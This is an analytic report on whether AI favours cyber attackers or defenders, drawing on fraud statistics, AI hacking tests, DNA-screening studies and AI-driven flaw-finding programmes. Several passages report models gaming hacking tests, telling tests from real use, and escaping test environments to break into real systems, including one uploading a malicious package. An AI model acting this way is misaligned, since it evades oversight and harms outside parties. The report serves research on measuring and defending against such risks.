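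Of all the software defences with a long record, this is probably the best example of deliberate acceleration. Google chose the class of flaws in advance, measured the results, and achieved a gain that an attacker cannot undo by searching harder. He has to look for a different kind of flaw or a different target. Google's count of zero-days used in attacks, across all companies' products, was 75 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and nearly half of those in 2025 were in business products such as firewalls and remote-access systems. Much of that software is still in C or C++. (Machine-checked proofs can rule out more kinds of flaw than a safer language can, but until recently they took too much expert work for most projects.)

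### Chip cards and encrypted websites

Few people choose a phone or a bank for its security, but a few large firms can impose a defence on everyone. Card companies did this with chips. A criminal who copies a magnetic stripe can make a working duplicate because the stripe's data never changes, whereas a chip produces a new code for each purchase. From January 2005, British shops that had not upgraded their terminals became liable for fraud that a chip would have prevented, and most soon upgraded.

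The British banking industry's figures show what criminals did next. (Totals include some smaller categories.)

| Losses on British cards | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £130m | £170m | £36m | £16m |
| Lost, stolen or intercepted cards | £187m | £64m | £61m | £101m |
| Purchases online, by phone or by post | £151m | £328m | £221m | £506m |
| Total | £505m | £610m | £341m | £671m |

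Card counterfeiting fell at first but had risen above its 2004 level by 2008. Criminals could still copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in countries without chip terminals, such as the United States. Counterfeiting then fell sharply as other countries adopted chips and banks got better at spotting suspicious foreign purchases. Meanwhile, fraud moved to remote purchases, where the chip isn't checked. By 2018 total losses were a third higher than in 2004.

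Chips probably prevented a great deal of fraud in shops, even though they pushed some of it elsewhere. Fraud on remote purchases rose four and a half times between 2000 and 2008, but British online shopping grew almost twelvefold over the same period, from £3.5 billion to £41.2 billion. Remote fraud later fell too, to about £400 million in 2024, after banks began asking customers to confirm many online purchases with a code or an app.

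Web encryption spread in a similar way. Without it, someone on the same café network can read a password as it travels to a website. The non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving websites free encryption certificates in 2015, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser started labelling all unencrypted sites "not secure". According to Google, the share of pages that Chrome users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% in 2020.

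This made mass eavesdropping much harder, but nobody has good figures on how many passwords thieves used to steal that way, so the reduction in harm is unknown. Criminals could also get certificates for their own sites, and encryption doesn't stop a site's operator from reading the passwords people enter. By the end of 2020, about 84% of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used encryption.

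### Reported losses

The losses Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $1.1 billion in 2015 to $4.2 billion in 2020, $16.6 billion in 2024 and almost $21 billion in 2025. The number of complaints tripled between 2015 and 2024, and the average loss per complaint rose from about $3,700 to $19,000.

These totals are a poor measure of software security, because fraud accounted for about 83% of the 2024 losses. Even a perfectly secure phone would not prevent a typical fraud, in which a stranger befriends the victim online and persuades him to put his savings into a fake investment.

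The totals also depend on how many victims report. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang in 2022, it found that only about a fifth of the gang's victims had gone to the police. If that share doubled, reported losses could double with no change in crime. Reported losses can be far lower than actual losses. Victims reported only $12.5 million in ransomware losses to the FBI in 2024, not counting lost business, while the company Chainalysis traced hundreds of millions of dollars in ransom payments worldwide.

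Surveys avoid part of this problem because they sample the public and include unreported crimes. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. That was the highest figure since comparable estimates began in 2017, but only about a quarter above the 2017 figure. Its estimate for hacking and computer viruses has been below the 2017 level in most years since. The survey counts incidents rather than money and covers a different country, but it suggests that American reports exaggerate the growth in crime.

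Part of the rise also reflects a larger online economy, but growth in online shopping explains only a modest part. American online retail sales grew about three and a half times between 2015 and 2024, while losses reported to the FBI grew about fifteenfold. Retail sales are an imperfect comparison for investment fraud, however. Card fraud is easier to compare with the spending it targets. Ross Anderson and colleagues found in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) that payment fraud had roughly doubled in value over seven years but fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

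### Ransoms and the time to exploitation

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, and often steal copies, then demand payment. Chainalysis estimates that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. It traces the payments through public cryptocurrency records, so its estimates do not depend on victims reporting attacks, but it has to revise them as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts.

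A smaller share of ransomware victims are paying. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, says that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups probably help, as do police operations that make gangs look less reliable. But attacks have not become rarer, and the number of victims that gangs named publicly rose by about half in 2025.

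Ransoms are also a small part of the damage. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production for weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, more than all the ransoms that Chainalysis counted worldwide that year.

Defenders have had less and less time to install fixes before attacks begin. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates that the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack using the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the fix came out.

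These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never used. They also depend on what share of the exploited flaws are zero-days. If half are zero-days first used 30 days before the fix, and the other half are first used 16 days after it, the average is minus seven days. More zero-days, or better detection of them, would lower the average even if attackers were no faster at exploiting flaws after a fix is published. Still, a company that installs fixes once a month is in more danger than it was in 2018.

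### Stable, improving or worsening?

| Measure | Direction up to 2025 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old flaws remaining in well-maintained software | Improving slowly | Moderate, because nobody measured search effort |
| Memory-safety flaws where new code uses safer languages | Improving quickly | Strong for Android |
| Card fraud as a share of payments | Stable or slightly improving | Moderate |
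| Ransom payments | Improving since 2023 | Moderate, but total damage may be rising |
| Reported cybercrime losses | Worsening | Strong on direction, weak on size |
| Time from fix to exploitation | Worsening | Fairly strong |
| Attacker's cost relative to defender's | Unknown | Very weak |

The last row comes closest to what most scholars mean by the offence–defence balance. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by six orders of magnitude. He writes that scholars lean towards thinking attackers have the advantage but have not reached a consensus, partly because they variously use "balance" to mean spending, damage or difficulty.

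Tabarrok's claim that computer attacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet is true, but it is consistent with every row of this table. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also describes a rough equilibrium in Computer Weekly's interview *Ciaran Martin* (2025). He attributes it partly to the fail-safes that safety-critical systems such as air traffic control tend to have, and partly to the most dangerous capabilities having belonged to states with reasons for restraint. If he is right, some of the stability has come from attackers' choices, and better software would not preserve that part if those capabilities spread to people with less to lose.

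## Controlled tests of AI in attack and defence

Controlled tests should detect early on if AI gives ordinary criminals the hacking skills that only a few states used to have. In these tests, researchers have an AI model attack or defend a system that can be broken into without harming anyone. They know what resources each side had, and they can repeat the contest, unlike a war. But most tests cover only attack or only defence, while the offence–defence balance depends on both.

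### Agents attacking and defending the same machines

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI attack and defence together in a hacking game. Two teams receive identical computers with security flaws, and each team tries to protect its own machine while breaking into the other. The researchers ran 23 matches of 15 minutes. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Defending agents had full control of their own machine, while attacking agents knew only the target's network address.

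| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Share | p-value against the break-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Did both and suffered no break-in | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

Defending agents succeeded almost twice as often as attacking agents when patching one flaw counted as a successful defence, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The advantage disappeared once defenders also had to keep their services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points because services stopped working.

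The stricter results come from 46 teams, too few to establish the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues describe. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the rates of break-ins and of patches that kept services running extends from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers' favour.

The result also depends on what counts as a successful defence. If every machine that attackers failed to break into counts, defence succeeded on 33 of the 46 machines, or 72%. But many of those attackers may have failed because they ran out of time or made mistakes, not because a defender stopped them.

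The match records show little evidence that patching kept attackers out. Attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing (24%). The rate was probably higher on patched machines because some had obvious flaws that both sides found, and attackers got in before the patch or through a different flaw. Patching itself is unlikely to have made the machines easier to attack.

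The tests had other limits. Fifteen minutes is too short for many attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is also much weaker than the models of late 2026. Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested. The paper recommends that defenders adopt this kind of software.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

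DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a larger test that covered only defence. In its AI Cyber Challenge, 42 teams built systems to find and fix software flaws without human help, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 in language-model credit.

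The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Teams scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, and about three times as many for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. Each program came with ready-made entry points for testing, which most software lacks.

Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Part of the increase in patching may be due to a rule change, because semifinal teams could score only for patching flaws they had found themselves. Patches in the final took 45 minutes on average.

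The teams therefore patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found. In the model of incomplete patching, greater effort on both sides eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find, so 80% is encouraging. But an attacker who ran the same systems and found the same 54 flaws would still have 11 unpatched ones to use.

The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists patches for 11 of the 12 in Java programs but for none of the six in C programs. The sample is small, but the gap matters because much of the world's most important software is written in C.

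DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. Tasks included proving that a flaw existed and checking bug reports, as well as patching, and several teams could succeed at the same task, so this is not the cost of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that at least one team patched. A single team would probably have spent less per flaw, because the teams duplicated each other's work. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the systems.

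DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source. Attackers can use the parts that find flaws too, but the parts that write patches mainly help defenders. After the final, DARPA offered the teams prizes for using their systems on important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

The newer contest used more realistic software than an earlier DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016, but nobody attacked the programs that the teams were defending. In the earlier contest, teams defended software written for the event and also attacked each other.

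### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

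AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. Constantin gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

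| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But all twelve runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model could break into others.

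The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A security team might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours exploring.

Even so, the test gives a measured cost for beating a particular defence, which the earlier record of software security lacks. Beating a network that specialists had taken months to build and secure cost $168 in model use. A real attacker would have other expenses, such as hiding his identity and paying for failed attacks. A real defender would also spend money on monitoring and response, which Zero Energy left out.

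Defenders could run the same model against their own networks and close any route it finds. Repeating the attack after each repair would show how quickly the cost of a break-in rises. That rate matters more for defensive acceleration than the cost of the first break-in.

Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for mistakes in the settings. AISI says they found and fixed several real problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. The models clearly helped, but a list of repairs does not show how much harder the platform became to attack.

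A second tester, the security company Irregular, also found a large recent improvement in attack. Irregular tests models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty grades are probably rough.

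### The length of a head start

AI companies can give defenders early access to a new model, but this helps only until attackers have something similar. Attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In 2026, AISI found that the best of these performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

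If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. The gap could be longer, because AISI warns that its estimate does not cover whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps in ability that began in spring 2026. Attackers might also get access sooner by stealing a closed model or getting around its safeguards.

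### Adding a defender

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders, partly because the strongest models may soon complete all the passive tests. It also reports that one model used the progress another model had made in an earlier attack, which saved time and money. Defenders who expel an intruder without closing the opening may therefore make the next attack cheaper.

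A few tests have included active defenders. In one set of 20 experiments, AI agents imitated five state-linked hacking groups and attacked two simulated networks, which other AI agents defended with standard monitoring software. The attackers broke into a company network in all ten experiments on it, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time, but failed to break into a military network in the other ten. The network seems to have affected the outcome more than which group the attackers imitated or which of two models ran the defence, but two networks are too few to show which features made the difference.

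### How tests can mislead

Hacking tests can overstate a model's ability, because a model may score by exploiting a weakness in the test without having the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Tests can also understate a model's ability. AISI found that models solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power, so a test that uses little may miss what a well-funded attacker could do. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could fail to detect a dangerous ability before release.

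### AI help for novices in a laboratory

The best test of AI assistance in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which measured whether AI helps novices do practical work. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work needed to produce a virus. The study randomly assigned them to work either with AI models or with the internet alone.

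Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

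That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a more than doubled chance of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the result may no longer hold. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

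The trial measured only a skill an attacker might need. A matching trial of defence might measure whether AI helps public health staff identify an outbreak sooner or helps laboratories develop a diagnostic test faster.

### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous requests. The software compares each order with known threats, so it may miss an unfamiliar version of a dangerous protein. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team of Microsoft researchers and partners, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the results through four screening programs.

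The programs were good at recognising the original proteins but unreliable on the redesigned ones, and one program missed most of them. The team warned the developers before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws. After updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work.

In this small but complete example of deliberately speeding up defence, the researchers looked for a weakness before any known attack had used it, helped to fix it and measured the improvement. The update could also spread quickly because a few developers supply screening software to many DNA companies, whereas a flaw in ordinary software may need fixing on millions of separate computers.

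However, the 97% comes from a single round. The researchers did not measure how well the updated programs would do against an attacker who adapted to them. They also did not make the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Screening cannot stop orders placed with companies that do not screen.

### What each test measured

| Test | Attack | Defence | Opponent who responds | Delay in deployment |
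|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-and-defence contests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Cyber Challenge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zero Energy | Yes | No | No | No |
| AISI's search of its own platform | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Novices in a laboratory | Yes | No | No | No |
| DNA-order screening | Yes | Yes | One round | Partly |

The last column may matter most. Suppose a company takes a week to write a patch and 30 days to test and install it. If AI cuts the writing time to 45 minutes, the company's systems are exposed for about 30 days instead of 37, a reduction of only 19%. An attacker working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy could complete more than 40 break-ins one after another in those 30 days.

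Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker can let an unreliable agent try a hundred times, but a hospital can't let one experiment on its systems that way. The defending agents that broke their own services in the 15-minute contests had a mild form of this problem.

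### A test that would settle more

A better test would have an attacker and a defender compete over a network that has to keep working. Simulated employees would use email, payroll and a website throughout, and the testers would penalise the defender for breaking any of these. They would also record what each side spent, whether the attacker got in, and how much damage he did.

No test so far has doubled both the attackers' and the defenders' budgets to see whether successful attacks become more or less common. Doing so would show whether the network being tested was in the offensive or the defensive phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

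The testers should also vary the delay before the defender may install each patch, perhaps from zero to a month. If defenders win only when there is no delay, spending on faster installation would do more good than spending on better tools to find flaws. Giving the defender a model a few months newer than the attacker's would show how much that head start helps, and continuing the contest after the attacker catches up would show whether the gain lasts.

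Such a test needs many more runs than the 23 matches of 2025. It would take about 170 runs under each condition to reliably detect a fall in the break-in rate from 50% to 35%. At $168 a run, running the attacker 340 times would cost about $57,000, which is cheap for research of this importance. The networks would cost more, because attacking one network repeatedly reveals little about others, so the test needs more than one, and Zero Energy alone took five months.

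The testers would also have to keep the agents contained. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

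## AI-found software flaws in the field, 2025–2026

In late 2024, a Google AI system made news by finding a single flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the flaw reached users. By mid-2026, software companies were using AI to find thousands of flaws, and Anthropic had given selected defenders a model it had not released to the public. No earlier attempt at defensive acceleration has covered so much software. This effort has clearly led to more discoveries and fixes, but it is much harder to tell whether it has reduced harm.

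### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations received early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. By June they had found more than 10,000, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), and Anthropic was admitting more partners. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic merged the project with another access programme in October.

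Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products, often without announcing what they found. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only this open-source work.

Software companies are fixing more flaws. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (Olivier, 2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July 2026, against 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft fixed 642, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs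 on Security, 2026). These companies also use other AI models, so Glasswing accounts for only part of the increase.

### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of its open-source findings on a public dashboard. The latest is from 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
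| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

(Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check.)

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure".

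Both numbers come from Anthropic. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, but the ledger lists only 217 of them as "fixed". Anthropic is probably still withholding details of the others while users install the patches. The higher number is therefore a better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, though neither number shows how many users have installed the patches.

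Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. That was up from 6% in May, when the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, according to a message on the security site Openwall (2026). But the backlog also grew, because reports rose by about 21 a day between the two counts and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

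The 12% is low partly because many of the reports are recent. The older reports are a fairer test. If all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them after more than five months. The true share is probably lower because some of the patches must be for later reports, although removing duplicates from the early reports would raise it. Open-source maintainers may therefore be below the one-half threshold in the model of incomplete patching, at least within six months of a report.

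One reason is that maintainers first have to work out which reports are correct. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. Anthropic says that outside firms confirm 94.2% of the findings they check, but that rate doesn't cover unchecked findings, and it includes real bugs that maintainers see no need to fix.

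Better checking might help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that verifies each finding before reporting it, and he says developers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He has an interest in the comparison, and his sample covers only 15 projects.

### Rediscovery and shorter deadlines

VulnCheck also found that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

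Other evidence of rediscovery is better. In an earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck noticed that several flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that rediscovery is increasing as models improve, but gives no rate. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details, and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days for both.

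When others are likely to rediscover a flaw, fixing it is more valuable and delay is more dangerous. Most of the maintainers' May reports still had no patch in November, so a strict 30-day disclosure deadline could reveal many flaws that attackers can still exploit. Anthropic says it will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

Anthropic's ledger may eventually help measure how useful the company's early search for flaws was. Each entry contains a dated digital fingerprint of a flaw, which others can later check against the full description. When attackers start using a flaw, researchers could see whether Claude had found it first and how much time the maintainer had to fix it.

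### Are attackers using more flaws?

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck thinks that researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Other causes of the increase include organisations clearing old backlogs and paying more attention to neglected open-source projects (APNIC, 2026, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*).

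The number of dangerous flaws has probably grown less than the total. The security company Trend Micro (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical roughly halved as the total grew. If the total doubled, the number of critical flaws stayed about the same.

VulnCheck says that attackers exploit a stable share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. At that share, an increase in recorded flaws from 48,150 to 100,222 would roughly double the number exploited, from about 674 to 1,403.

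The actual increase from 2025 was smaller because the share was higher that year. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025.

| Period | Flaws recorded | Newly listed as exploited | Second figure as a share of the first | Newly listed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% | 2.4 |
| 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | 1,363 | 1.4% | 4.3 |

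The daily number of newly exploited flaws therefore rose by nearly 80%, even though the share fell. (Some of the newly listed flaws date from earlier years.)

Most of that increase seems to have come after June. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six months. Subtracting these from the November total leaves 868 since the start of July, or more than six a day. If VulnCheck counted both periods the same way, the rate more than doubled. But VulnCheck may have added new sources or older cases, so this calculation is only suggestive.

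Google's figures also suggest a rise. Its researchers found 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). The monthly average rose by about two-thirds.

A week earlier, Martin had written that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is consistent with Google's figures, because exploitation can rise substantially and still rise less than patching. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks, since criminals may use a flaw against one company or thousands.

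A falling share of exploited flaws doesn't show that defence is winning either. If researchers found 50,000 flaws that no attacker wanted, the share would halve without preventing any attacks. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Nobody knows how many of the other 1,047 attackers would have used if defenders had not found them.

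Evidence on whether attacks are getting faster is mixed. According to Garrity, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. But attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, hardly more than in 2024 or 2025. The security company Recorded Future uses a different measure and says the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24, according to the insurance news site Carrier Management (2026).

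Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI mainly to study patches and build attacks on already public flaws, rather than to find new ones. In October, for example, attackers began exploiting Node2Shell, a critical flaw in the programming tools Node.js and .NET, after both had received a fix (Claessens, 2026).

### PHP2Shell

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers had to deal with two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, while news of them was spreading.

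| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Security researchers audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models, found the flaws and reported them to its developers |
| Leak | Word got out early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes |
| Emergency measures | The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites |
| Patch, 21 October | PHP released emergency fixes |
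| Attacks, by 26 October | Attackers broke into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable |

The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) describes the discovery and the patch. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) covers the leak and the restrictions on websites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports the attacks on the decoys but no known mass exploitation at that point.

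Defenders probably did well here, because they found the flaws first and most websites had at least a chance to update before working attacks appeared. But five days is too short to rule out serious harm, since a careful intruder may stay hidden for months. It is also unclear whether attackers would have found the flaws that year without the audits. If not, the audits may have increased the danger at first while removing it in the long run.

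### Harm from defensive work

Website operators who limited access because of PHP2Shell accepted a small but certain harm to avoid the risk of a larger one. Rushing to install patches involves a similar choice, because an untested patch can break the system it is meant to protect.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That is the only confirmed case, so the evidence does not support blaming patching for the other outages.

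Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on the flaw. Suppose installing it immediately has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $200,000, and two weeks of testing would remove this risk. Testing then saves $2,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $2 million, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.1 percentage points. Most flaws probably meet this condition, because attackers never use them, but a flaw like PHP2Shell does not.

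A US government directive of June 2026 follows this logic. It requires federal agencies to consider whether a system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to install the fix.

Security tests have done harm too. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay isolated. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models entered outside systems during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package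 to a public software repository.

Anthropic's review *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Companies need such tests to learn what their models can do, and badly isolated tests become riskier as the models get better at breaking in.

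### Organisations that update slowly

A patch protects only the organisations that install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls those that lag behind "trailing-edge organizations". They often have old software, few security staff and no routine for installing updates quickly. According to a British government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

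The paper argues that many of these businesses have been safe mainly because attacking them was not worth the effort. A break-in used to require hours of skilled labour from people who were scarce and risked arrest. Suppose one attempt in ten against a small firm succeeds and earns the criminal $20,000. An attempt is then worth $2,000 on average, so it loses money if the labour costs $5,000. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the firm becomes a profitable target even though its defences are as good as before.

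Such firms tend to spend more on security only after a serious attack. They also have too little incentive to prevent one, because much of the cost falls on customers whose data leaks.

The shorter deadlines that suit fast-moving companies may make this worse. Anthropic will now publish the technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, rather than 45. A firm that updates every 90 days has an even chance of still being exposed at 45 days and a two-in-three chance at 30. Updating this slowly is common. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, even flaws under active attack typically take three months to patch.

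Slow updating may matter less for firms that rely on large cloud providers, which install many fixes for them. Patches also don't fix every weakness. Michael Jepson, who tests company defences, says in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) that he commonly finds weak passwords, badly configured systems and poor monitoring.

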